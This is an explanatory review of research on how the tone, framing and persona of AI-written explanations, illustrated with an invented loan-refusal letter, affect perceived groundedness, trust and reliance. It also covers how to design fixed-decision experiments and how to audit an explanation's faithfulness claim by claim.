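# How the Wording and Persona of AI Explanations Affect Perceived Groundedness and Trust in Automated Decisions

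## What wording can change when the decision stays the same

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or recommend decisions about people, often with a written explanation. An explanation can present the same reasons in a friendly or stiff tone, with more or less certainty, and under the name of a doctor, a colleague or no one at all. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether these differences alone can make the reasons seem better supported than they are, and whether they lead people to trust or follow a system more than its accuracy warrants.

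An invented case helps to keep the parts separate. A bank uses a model to screen loan applications. One applicant spends 48% of monthly income on debt payments (the debt-to-income ratio), has missed two payments and has been in the current job for seven months. The model refuses the loan, and the bank could send any of these four explanations:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | We have declined your application. Your debt-to-income ratio is 48%, you have missed two payments, and you have been in your current job for seven months. |
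| Warm | Thank you for coming to us. We know this is not the answer you hoped for, and we are sorry. We have declined your application. Your debt-to-income ratio is 48%, you have missed two payments, and you have been in your current job for seven months. |
| Authoritative | We have declined your application. Be clear about the reasons: your debt-to-income ratio is 48%, you have missed two payments, and you have been in your current job for seven months. |
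| Persona | As your senior credit adviser, I have declined your application. Your debt-to-income ratio is 48%, you have missed two payments, and you have been in your current job for seven months. |

In the table, the decision is the refusal, and the reasons are the ratio, the missed payments and the short time in the job. Everything else is wording, which the bank can change without altering the model or the applicant's file. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025) makes the same distinction between an explanation's content and its expression.

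Wording covers framing, tone and persona. Framing is the choice of emphasis and presentation for a given set of reasons. For example, the bank might put the job first, or write that 52% of income remains after debt payments. Tone is the manner of the wording. For their experiments, Okoso and colleagues defined a neutral tone by its restrained emotion and "simple and direct language", and an authoritative one by its "confident and assertive language". A persona is a character or role that designers give the system through a label, a style or both. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) distinguishes a persona, a fictional character who may have a name, a job and a history, from personality, a stable set of traits. Designers of text-only systems can signal a role with a title such as "Dr." or with technical vocabulary. Tone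 and persona tend to change together, since a bank that invents a senior adviser will probably want that adviser to sound authoritative.

### Grounded, faithful and convincing

Groundedness is the degree to which the evidence available to the system supports the claims in an explanation. That evidence may be the case data, the system's sources or the factors that drove the decision. Researchers can score groundedness by, for example, calculating the share of claims that the evidence supports. In the loan case, payslips and a credit record support all three reasons, so the reasons are equally grounded in all four versions. The persona version also claims that a senior credit adviser made the decision, which nothing in the file supports.

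Perceived groundedness is how well supported a reader judges an explanation to be. Researchers measure it as credibility, perceived accuracy or perceived factual correctness. It can change even when the actual support for the explanation stays the same.

Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that actually produced the decision. Suppose the bank's engineers rerun the application with a ratio of 25%, no missed payments and ten years in the job, and the model still refuses. Then they restore the original figures, change only the postcode, and the model approves. Every statement about the applicant in the letter is still true, but the letter gives the wrong reasons for the refusal, and an applicant who spends a year paying down debt because of it will be refused again.

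Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences, such as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system because the more plausible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. So neither the applicant's opinion of the letter nor a loan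 officer's improved performance can show whether the letter is faithful. The engineers' reruns are at least the right kind of evidence, though Jacovi and Goldberg would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

The opposite failure also occurs, when a reader does not believe an explanation that is grounded and faithful. Suppose the model really does weigh the three stated factors, but the applicant left an old job for a better-paid one, regards seven months in the new job as a sign of success, and takes the neutral letter for boilerplate. A warmer letter might persuade the applicant, but it might work just as well for the bank whose model relies on postcodes.

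*Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that how grounded an explanation seems depends only loosely on how grounded it is. In the study, 28 people read explanations of why a message might be a scam and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities including helpfulness and perceived grounding, meaning how far an explanation referred to specific cues in the message. Explanations built on the words that had most influenced the scam detector scored 3.89 for grounding, while those a language model wrote without that evidence scored 3.96. The researchers also had the language model cite the detector's cues while playing them down, for example by describing a threat to suspend a bank account as routine security. Helpfulness ratings then dropped from 4.27 to 3.00, but perceived grounding fell only from 3.89 to 3.66, so readers found these explanations less useful but still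 credited them with evidence. The sample is small, and explanations that mention cues will naturally score well on a question about references to cues. Adding a supportive or an analytical style made only a modest difference, and the researchers pooled the two styles, so the human ratings do not show the effect of each.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards the system, which studies usually measure with rating scales, while reliance is what the reader does. A loan officer relies on the model by confirming its refusal, and an applicant relies on it by accepting the refusal instead of contesting it. People can trust a system without relying on it. Okoso and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but then ignored its suggestions, perhaps because they thought they could do better themselves.

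A rise in trust ratings is hard to interpret alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who saw charts of a model's workings reported more understanding and trust when the charts came with text written by a language model. This finding is about attitudes, and adding text is a larger change than rewording it. Whether the extra trust was deserved depends on how good the model being explained was.

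Calibration is the match between how much people trust or rely on a system and how often it is right. Suppose 80 of every 100 refusals by the bank's model are correct. An officer who confirms all 100 confirms 20 wrong ones, which is overreliance. A colleague who overturns half of the correct ones makes 40 mistakes of the other kind, which is underreliance. If a change of wording makes officers more willing to confirm refusals, whether correct or incorrect, their trust rises but they catch fewer errors. Researchers therefore compare reliance on right outputs with reliance on wrong ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when it doesn't. Trust can fail to match quality even when people compare answers side by side. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw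 pairs of answers from systems that look up documents before responding, and they did not always trust the answer of higher objective quality more.

### Why wording might matter at all

A polite greeting has no bearing on whether somebody missed two payments, so its effect on belief needs explaining. The best-known candidate explanation is in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), which describes two routes by which a message changes an attitude. People on the central route weigh the arguments, while those on the peripheral route rely on some simple feature of the situation, such as an attractive or expert source, without examining the arguments' merits. "Elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments, and it comes in degrees. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, such as whether the matter affects them, and on their ability,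 which includes knowledge and freedom from distraction. As either declines, surface cues have more influence.

The applicant has every reason to read the letter closely but may not know whether 48% is high. Petty and Cacioppo expect a person in that position to rely on cues such as the credibility of the source. The loan officer knows what 48% means but may have dozens of files to review that day and little attention for each. The model therefore predicts that wording will have some effect on both of them, for different reasons, and the least effect on an expert with time and a stake in the answer. It also predicts that attitudes based on cues fade sooner and guide behaviour less than attitudes based on arguments. If that holds here, a trust rating taken a minute after reading could overstate the wording's effect a month later.

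The model does not predict the direction of the effect. The same feature can serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how hard people think. The title "Senior credit adviser" might reassure the applicant or make them read more suspiciously. Petty and Cacioppo started from a literature in which expert sources sometimes increased agreement, sometimes had no effect and sometimes reduced it. Because the model is compatible with all three results, experiments need to record how carefully people read as well as what they conclude.

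The elaboration likelihood model also has critics. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, argued that earlier tests had confused an argument's strength with its valence, roughly how desirable the consequences it mentions are. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed replacing the model's two routes with one, in which a job title and a debt ratio are both evidence and the reader uses whichever is easier to process. The two accounts differ less than they might seem to for the loan letter, because a job title is easier to process than a debt ratio.

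A second line of theory holds that people judge one another mainly by warmth, which is perceived intent, and competence, which is perceived ability to act on that intent (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007). In research reviewed in their paper, *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, these two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour, and people judged warmth first. A later review, Fiske's *Stereotype Content*, places friendliness and trustworthiness under warmth, and capability and assertiveness under competence. On this account, the warm letter's apology would improve the reader's view of the bank's intentions, and the authoritative letter's bluntness might improve the reader's view of its ability. Fiske and colleagues add that people treat unkind behaviour as revealing but discount kind behaviour as good manners, so one cold sentence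 in a refusal could do more harm than a friendly one does good.

These findings concern people judging other people and messages that argue for a position, whereas an automated decision letter comes from software and reports a decision already taken. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) drew on both theories in an experiment with 407 participants, who read expert advice on a fictional city's flood barrier and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments, but it was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and it either did or did not explain things in terms of the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant that made no use of the participant's background was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced persuasion, and neither change had a detectable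 effect on the decisions people made. The task had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure calibration. Still, a designer who took the theories as settled might well have chosen the warm assistant, so it is safer to treat them as hypotheses to test.

### Cues that track reliability and cues that do not

Surface cues can be good evidence. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) point out that nobody can examine everything and that people's rules of thumb often work. Problems arise when a cue triggers a rule that has little basis. One of their examples is the "explainability heuristic", in which people judge a system capable because it gives explanations, without considering what the explanations contain.

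Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted when its creator uses it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the model (its ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process), and it leads the intended readers to well-calibrated trust. "Senior credit adviser" is not truthful, because no adviser looked at the file. The apology in the warm letter may be sincere and may even reflect the bank's intentions, but it is unrelated to how often the model is right. The authoritative manner has the same defect if the bank uses it in every letter, because readers then cannot use it to tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one.

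By contrast, the phrase "this was a close decision" would carry information about reliability if the bank used it only when the model's score was near the cut-off, and if refusals near the cut-off did turn out wrong more often. It would still have to meet the third condition, which Liao and Sundar would test by varying the model's quality and checking whether readers' trust changes with it. Where that test is too expensive, they suggest asking whether readers have the ability and motivation to examine the cue properly or, if not, whether the cue is unlikely to trigger an unfounded rule of thumb.

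The bank can still send warm letters. Liao and Sundar accept that some irrelevant cues serve other purposes, and they recommend making those cues less prominent while people are forming their trust, or directing attention to more relevant ones. They also favour cues that take money or effort to produce, such as an audit trail or certification by an outside board, because a careless lender cannot copy these as easily as a confident tone.

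Language models have made it easy to change the tone of an explanation. A bank once needed a writer for each new version of a letter; now a developer can follow OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* and define the manner of every response in the model's standing instructions. Consumers can choose a style from a menu. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users can keep the Default style or select Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical, and the choice does not alter what the assistant can do. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, describes further controls for warmth and enthusiasm. She advises turning them down because, she argues, a compliment in the first line makes people read the rest too kindly. She offers no data, but she is describing the peripheral route in everyday language.

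The help page also prints answers to the same question in each style, and the answers differ in content too. When asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT answers yes in every style. The Default answer also names the fungus and describes the antimicrobial secretions the ants use to protect it, while the Efficient answer omits both. Comparing readers' trust in those two answers would therefore not show whether readers had responded to the style or to the missing facts.

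## Designing an experiment in which only the wording changes

A fixed-decision experiment keeps the decision and its reasons the same and varies only the wording of the explanation. The experimenter lists the claims in the explanation, rewrites it in each style, and checks that every version makes the same claims as strongly as the original. After also checking that readers notice the style, the experimenter randomly assigns readers to versions and measures what they do as well as what they say. Most of the difficulty is in the rewriting and the two checks.

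### Freezing the decision and listing the claims

The experimenter freezes a decision by generating it once, with its reasons, and showing everyone that saved output. If the bank called its model again for each version of the loan letter, the reasons might change along with the tone. The rest of the experiment has to stay fixed too. For experiments on how to frame a message, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recommends holding constant the factual content, the questionnaire, the order of the questions, the identifiers and the response scales.

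The saved set should include some wrong decisions, so that the experiment can compare reliance on right and wrong ones.

The experimenter then lists the claims. The neutral loan letter contains five: the bank has refused the loan, the debt-to-income ratio is 48%, the applicant has missed two payments, the applicant has been in the job for seven months, and these three facts are the reasons for the refusal. The fifth is easy to miss because the letter only implies it, by putting the facts straight after the decision. A rewrite could easily change it to "these were among the reasons" or "the main reason was your debt". Each entry also needs to record the claim's strength, meaning both its certainty ("may", "will") and its size ("slightly", "moderately").

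### Rewriting without changing the strength

Language models make the rewriting quick, but they often change how certain a text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrases were more or less certain than the original. Asking for a newspaper style raised the highest rate to 75%. Rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports, at 12.5% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiologist had mentioned lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

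Telling the model to preserve certainty helps only partly. Belem and colleagues added that instruction to a prompt that also told the model to keep the meaning and invent nothing. Increases and decreases in certainty were then roughly balanced, but about 40% of the rewrites still differed in certainty from their source. Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Each version of a letter should therefore come directly from the neutral text, not from another restyled version.

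Models can also weaken claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models revised paragraphs from computer science papers when asked to make them hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. In a related test, six models softened only 3% to 11% of claims when asked to polish the text. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6-astra retracted claims as often as it did when asked to prepare the text for peer review. These were academic paragraphs, but a developer who asks a model for a "careful, accurate" formal letter could also get weaker claims.

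One way to limit unintended changes is to edit individual words by hand or by rule. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, made hedged, neutral and confident versions of an explanation by swapping markers such as "perhaps", "likely" and "definitely", and they checked that the swaps had not changed features such as length. This method works when the style consists of a few words and the experimenter wants to vary certainty itself, but it cannot make a letter warm or funny.

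### Checking the claims, then the style

Liao and colleagues recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped a claim, or limited it to the settings the authors tested. The same labels work for a decision letter, with one more for claims the rewrite adds, such as the senior credit adviser's part in the decision.

Many studies rely on a similarity score instead, which can miss the changes that matter. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), posts rewritten by AI had an average similarity of 0.861 to the originals, on a scale where identical texts score 1, yet they were reliably longer. Even the prompt that asked for an additional idea produced a score of 0.826, against 0.884 for a plain request to refine the post. If adding an idea lowers the score so little, changing "can" to "will" would probably barely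 affect it. Small hedges are just as easy to overlook. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) describes a common failure in which "30%" becomes "roughly 30%". In the loan letter, "roughly 48%" would suggest that the bank had not calculated the figure.

Belem and colleagues offer a better check of strength. A judge sees the original and the rewrite as Text A and Text B, without knowing which is which, and marks on a five-point scale which one expresses the main finding with more certainty. They used a language model as the judge, asked it twice with the order reversed, and counted contradictory answers as ties. They also had 129 people judge 240 of the pairs. The model's answers matched the consensus better than the average individual's did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). A bank comparing only four letters can use human judges, but it needs more than one because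 people in the study agreed with one another only weakly.

If a rewrite fails the check and can't be fixed, the experimenter can still report the failure. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) used rewritten articles to test how language models judge news. Rewriting cut the average article from 231 words to 139 and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. The paper therefore calls the experiment a diagnostic test and does not claim to have isolated the effect of style.

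The experiment also needs a check that the style changed, since a rewrite can preserve every claim by hardly changing anything. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) combined text statistics, a language-model judge and human labellers who did not know which style each explanation was supposed to have. A separate group of readers can label the styles before the experiment. Participants can also answer a question about style at the end, after their decisions are final.

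### Assigning readers and recording what they do

Random assignment spreads differences in age, financial worries and attitudes to AI across the versions, so sceptics are unlikely to be concentrated in one. It works best when each reader's answer reflects only one version. Park and colleagues gave each of 800 people a single explanation of a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. Some explanations contained planted errors.

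In their study, readers of the confident explanations had about 39% lower odds of reporting an error than readers of the neutral ones, but agreement with the verdict and trust in the system did not change detectably. A survey that measured only trust would have missed the drop in error reporting.

Halimeh and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. Their 529 participants chose instant coffee or hotels from recommendations with different explanations. Plain information about sustainability improved people's opinion of the explanations without changing what they chose. Framing the same information raised the share of sustainable choices to 69%, and a message about what other people do raised it to 67%, although that message arguably adds a claim as well as changing the wording. Another group saw no sustainability information, so the researchers could separate the effect of the information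 (plain against none) from the effect of its presentation (framed against plain). A bank could copy this design by adding a letter that gives no reasons.

Useful behaviours to record for the loan letter include whether applicants ask for a review and whether officers open the file before confirming a refusal.

### A worked example: films, opinions and reoffending

Okoso and colleagues followed much of this procedure in three experiments on tone. They recruited people in English-speaking countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person took part in only one experiment.

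| Experiment | Participants | Text attributed to the AI | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 292 | An advertisement for a fictional film | How much they wanted to watch it (1–7) |
| Opinions | 338 | An argument for one side of a public controversy, such as school uniforms | Their agreement, confidence and knowledge (each 1–7) |
| Reoffending | 215 | A risk score for a defendant, with reasons | Their own estimate of the risk (1–10) and their confidence in it (1–7) |

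All participants went through the same items three times, with no explanation in phase one and a neutral explanation in phase two. In phase three, each group read the explanation in its assigned tone: formal, authoritative, humorous, neutral again, or a fifth tone that was romantic in the film experiment and casual in the other two.

The main measure was each person's average change in agreement between phases two and three. Someone who rated their agreement with five topics as 5, 4, 6, 3 and 5 after the neutral arguments, and as 4, 4, 5, 3 and 5 after the humorous ones, would score −0.4. The researchers compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which gives F, the variation between groups relative to the variation within them, and p, the probability of an F at least that large if tone made no difference. The group that read neutral text twice shows how much answers change through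 repetition alone.

| Experiment | Measure | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Wish to watch | 1.60 | 0.18 |
| Opinions | Agreement | 4.40 | 0.002 |
| Opinions | Confidence | 2.45 | 0.046 |
| Opinions | Self-rated knowledge | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Reoffending | Risk estimate | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Reoffending | Confidence | 2.52 | 0.042 |

The clearest result is that humour reduced agreement. The neutral arguments had moved people towards the side being argued for, and the humorous versions moved them back. The humorous group differed significantly from the neutral group (p = 0.006), the formal group (p = 0.007) and the authoritative group (p = 0.020). No other pair differed significantly, so the authoritative tone did not detectably increase agreement compared with the neutral tone.

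The two results for confidence are weaker. Tone had an overall effect in both experiments, but no pair of tones differed significantly in either. The pairs closest to significance were formal and humorous for opinions (p = 0.08) and casual and neutral for reoffending (p = 0.072). Running six tests also makes it more likely that at least one p falls below 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p below about 0.008, and only the result for agreement meets that threshold.

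The p of 0.95 for risk estimates does not rule out an effect of tone. The researchers used the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a participant who moved two points towards the AI's score counted the same as one who moved two points away. Four of the five groups also had only 35 to 45 people, short of the planned 50. No tone appeared to make people revise their estimates more, but a tone could have drawn people towards the AI's score without this test detecting it.

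Age had significant effects only in the film experiment. The older the participants were, the more the formal tone raised their wish to watch a film (r = 0.31, adjusted p = 0.033) and the more the romantic tone lowered it (r = −0.31, adjusted p = 0.046). Humour also tended to put older participants off, but not significantly (adjusted p = 0.09). Okoso and colleagues conclude that tone influences older users more in general, but their significant evidence comes only from film advertisements.

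The effect of tone differed significantly by gender for film ratings (p = 0.047), risk estimates (p = 0.013) and confidence in those estimates (p = 0.015), but follow-up tests did not identify which tones were responsible. Romantic advertisements tended to raise men's ratings and lower women's (adjusted p = 0.12), and women tended to revise their risk estimates more after authoritative explanations (p = 0.067). Such trends deserve little weight. The paper also calls a link between age and revised risk estimates near-significant (adjusted p = 0.16), but that link appeared in the group that read neutral text twice, so a change of tone could not have caused it.

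Opposite reactions may also cancel out in an average. One participant found the authoritative explanations of reoffending risk "persuasive and logical", while another thought "the extreme language undermined the accuracy". If readers split evenly between these views, the average would hardly change, even though the wording had affected how well supported each reader found the explanation.

### Whether the content really stayed the same

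Okoso and colleagues describe the content of the explanations in phases two and three as identical. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each text to fit a definition of the tone without changing the content or meaning, but they report no systematic check that the meaning stayed the same. Their own examples show that it sometimes changed. For instance, cancelling student debt "can reduce" graduates' financial stress in the neutral version of one argument but "will decisively reduce" it in the authoritative version.

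The explanation of one defendant's risk also changed. The defendant was 51, had one earlier offence and was charged with driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs.

| Tone | Overall risk | Effect of the driving charge on the risk | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "low" | "slightly elevates" | – |
| Formal | "relatively low" | "moderately elevate" | Both phrases suggest more risk |
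| Authoritative | "low" | "marginally elevates" | Little or none |
| Casual | "isn't likely to re-offend much" | "bump up the risk a bit" | Little or none |
| Humorous | "more likely to be found napping than reoffending" | "adds a sprinkle of risk" | Suggests less risk, and adds a taste for knitting that is not in the file |

The humorous texts matter most, because humour produced the only clear effect. The humorous argument about student debt compares cancellation to "a financial spa day", leaves out forgiveness and bankruptcy as the ways to achieve it, and says only that it "might" benefit the economy. Okoso and colleagues plausibly suggest that humour seemed unserious and so made the arguments less credible. But if the other humorous arguments changed in the same way, readers may have agreed less because they had read a weaker case, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

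The problem arises partly because the authoritative tone is defined as confident and assertive. A model that has to make "can reduce" sound more assertive has few options other than "will reduce". An experimenter can treat certainty as part of the tone and say so in the results, or keep every "can" and "slightly" in the list of claims unchanged and express authority elsewhere, as the bank's authoritative letter does with "Be clear about the reasons".

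Another difficulty is that neutral wording always came first. This gave every group the same baseline, but the experiment therefore measured how people reacted to a switch from neutral to, say, humorous wording, after they had already answered each item twice. A loan applicant will receive only one letter, with no neutral version before it. Memory of their earlier answers may have shrunk the effect, while the abruptness of the switch may have enlarged it. The group that read neutral text twice controls for the repetition but not for the switch.

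Finally, the researchers did not vary whether the advice was correct. They asked GPT-4o to assess 100 defendants, and its risk category matched that of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants, in 54 cases. They drew their 30 test cases from those 54. A COMPAS score is itself a prediction, so a match does not mean that the advice was right. The film and opinion tasks had no correct answers, so none of the three experiments can show whether a tone increased overreliance or underreliance. To test this, a bank would need past loans with known outcomes, including some that its model predicted incorrectly.

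### One version or several

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, found that results can depend on whether people rate explanations or rank them. They asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using AI assistants to find headlines. For each of two articles, participants read 11 responses one at a time and rated whether each made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked smaller sets by trustworthiness. Some responses gave only a headline, and others explained it before or after giving it. One opened by claiming long and careful thought but gave no reasons, and some included deliberately false explanations. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote nearly all the responses.

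The ratings did not differ significantly between types of response (p = 0.60 for trust), and most people agreed somewhat or strongly that they trusted every assistant. But the rankings differed sharply. People ranked headlines with explanations above the one that only claimed careful thought, and false explanations below honest ones.

Sharma and colleagues go beyond their data when they conclude that people seem to trust whatever response they see in isolation, including a deceptive one. Failing to find a difference does not show that trust was equal, and participants did not really rate the responses in isolation, since by the last one they had read ten others about the same article. The headlines also varied, so the experiment did not hold the decision fixed. The study does show how much the choice of measure matters. A ranking forces people to put one response above another, however slight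 their preference, whereas a five-point scale on which nearly everyone agrees leaves little room for differences to appear.

The best design depends on how people will encounter the text. An applicant receives one letter, so separate groups should each read one version. A loan officer sees the same house style in many files, so each officer in the experiment should see one style across many cases, including both correct and incorrect decisions. Side-by-side comparison suits products that let users choose among styles, since those users will compare them. Writers can also use it while drafting to check whether readers notice the difference between two letters.

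A single-exposure design needs many participants because each person rates only one text. Park and colleagues needed 800 people to obtain 800 ratings of trust, whereas the 99 people in the headline study gave 66 ratings each, more than 6,500 in all. But when people rate many texts, their later answers may depend on the texts they read earlier.

### Simulated readers

An experimenter can collect thousands of ratings in an afternoon by asking a language model to answer as a reader. Zhu and colleagues did this for 12 studies with industry partners. They gave the model a profile of each simulated person, with details such as age, income and attitudes, then showed it the material being tested.

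One of the studies simulated 1,000 young users of a music and wellbeing service, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after an opening message that emphasised science, used the voice of a warm peer, or began by asking how they felt. In the GPT-5.6-Sol simulation with reader profiles, the warm message scored 0.093 points below the scientific one. Without profiles the gap was 0.640 points, almost seven times as large. With Claude Opus 5 and profiles, it was 0.208. The direction was the same each time, and it fits the experiment by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang in which a warm assistant persuaded real people less. But a service might accept a loss of 0.093 points for a kinder message and not a loss of 0.640, and the simulation gives no way to choose between these estimates. The three messages also differed in content, so even a perfect simulation would not have isolated the effect of warmth.

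In another of the studies, simulated clients considered revised terms in an accountant's contract. With client profiles in the prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted new payment and liability terms together 17 percentage points more often than new liability terms alone. Without profiles, it accepted the combination 15.5 points less often. Zhu and colleagues caution that the two runs also used differently assembled prompts, so the missing profiles may not explain the whole reversal. Answers also depend on the model. Two models answering for the same simulated customers in the same situations chose the same price from a list only 27% of the time.

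Large simulated samples can make such figures look more certain than they are. The paper's confidence intervals describe variation within the simulation, and it states that neither these intervals nor agreement between models measures how far the results are from real people's behaviour. Another thousand simulated readers would narrow the intervals around 0.093 and 0.640 without showing which figure was closer to the truth. Only matched answers from people could show that, and these studies did not include any.

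Simulated readers are more useful for preparing an experiment with people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the researchers first had simulated users revise AI-written summaries for a particular audience. The results levelled off early, so they reduced the number of conditions and asked each human participant to work through only ten summaries. A bank could similarly use simulated readers to find a confusing question or a claim missing from one version of its letter. Dropping a tone because simulated readers were indifferent to it would be riskier, since readers with different profiles might have responded differently.

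## Measuring whether an explanation is grounded and whether it seems so

An auditor can measure how well grounded an explanation is by taking the list of claims used to compare rewrites and checking each claim against the evidence, without consulting readers. Readers are needed to measure how well grounded the explanation seems, and they often disagree with the audit and with one another.

### Auditing an explanation claim by claim

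Each reason in a decision letter contains two claims. For example, "Your debt-to-income ratio is 48%" describes the applicant, and payslips and a credit record can confirm it. Given as a reason, it also implies that the ratio counted against the applicant, and confirming that requires evidence about the model. The auditor looks for both kinds of evidence, then counts the supported reasons, the invented ones and any decisive factors the letter leaves out.

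Evidence about the model often comes from SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature (a fact the model uses) pushed a prediction up or down. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, automated the comparison between an explanation and a table of SHAP results. One language model writes the explanation. Another extracts each feature's value, direction of influence and importance rank from the text, and a simple program checks them against the table. In one example, the explanation listed a student's score for going out as 5 when the table had 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the ranks of two features. The first model then uses the list of errors to revise the explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, three rounds cut the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

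In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) similarly audited explanations of refused loans and other adverse decisions. They gave five language models the three most influential features in each case. On the loan data, GPT-4o mini mentioned 94.7% of those features and gave 96.1% of values correctly, but it got the direction of influence right only 60.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.0% of the time. Across all the data, 86% of the direction errors presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. For instance, having no checking account could count in an applicant's favour, but it sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. An audit that checked only whether each feature appeared in the text would miss them.

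These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, yet GPT-4o mini reversed its effect in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for 70% of men and only 37% of women. A bank that looked only at the model's overall error rate could miss this kind of problem.

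An audit also depends on the accuracy of its reference. He and Martens assume that the SHAP table describes the model correctly, so any error there would carry over into the results. Reruns like those by the bank's engineers could test that assumption. The extraction step can fail too, although Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. When the decision-maker is a language model, auditors can also use the test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which measures whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped on average but gave no detectable benefit for some combinations of model and dataset.

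The auditor should record the strength of each claim separately. Belem and colleagues found that older tools, which score the certainty of each text on its own, gave uniformly high scores and missed deliberate changes, so their own judge compares two texts side by side. If a general score for factual consistency also reflects strength, a low score could mean a changed fact or just an added "perhaps". In *Style over Substance?* (2026), papers rewritten in a less confident style had an average consistency score of 0.895 when compared with the originals. The score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and boosters (words such as "clearly") from the comparison.

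### How VEXA scores restyled explanations

*VEXA* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) combined an audit of this kind with deliberate changes of style. The system explains why an email, text message or social media post looks like a scam. A detector first classifies the message. A version of SHAP then scores how much each word contributed to the verdict, and the system discards common words but keeps web links, mentions of money and emphatic punctuation. The system selects one of two personas, and a language model then writes the explanation from the original message, the list of decisive words and the persona's instructions.

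The personas describe imagined readers, unlike the bank's senior credit adviser, who is an imagined writer. The high-vulnerability reader is anxious, agreeable and not very conscientious, and gets a calmer explanation with more context. The low-vulnerability reader has the opposite traits and gets a concise, analytical explanation.

Faithfulness in VEXA is the share of decisive words that the explanation mentions:

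faithfulness = decisive words mentioned in the explanation ÷ all decisive words

If the detector relied on "urgent", "prize", "claim" and a web link, and the explanation mentions three of these four, it scores 0.75. The researchers also scored correctness and measured reading difficulty as a US school grade.

| Condition | Faithfulness | Correctness | School grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector evidence | not reported | 0.366 | 13.93 |
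| Evidence, neutral style | 0.749 | 0.592 | 14.05 |
| Evidence, high-vulnerability persona | 0.745 | 0.538 | 12.01 |
| Evidence, low-vulnerability persona | 0.746 | 0.636 | 14.39 |

The personas barely changed faithfulness, which suggests that a language model can restyle an explanation and still mention the same evidence. However, the instructions listed the decisive words, so the score partly measures how well the model followed instructions. The first row is missing this score, although the detector had decisive words for those messages too. Counting how many of them appeared in explanations written without the list would have shown what the list added.

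Because the formula matches words, an explanation that warns of "pressure to reply at once" gets no credit for the decisive word "urgent", while one that calls an urgent request perfectly normal gets full credit. Some texts in the earlier study of scam explanations cited the detector's cues while playing them down, and these could score very well.

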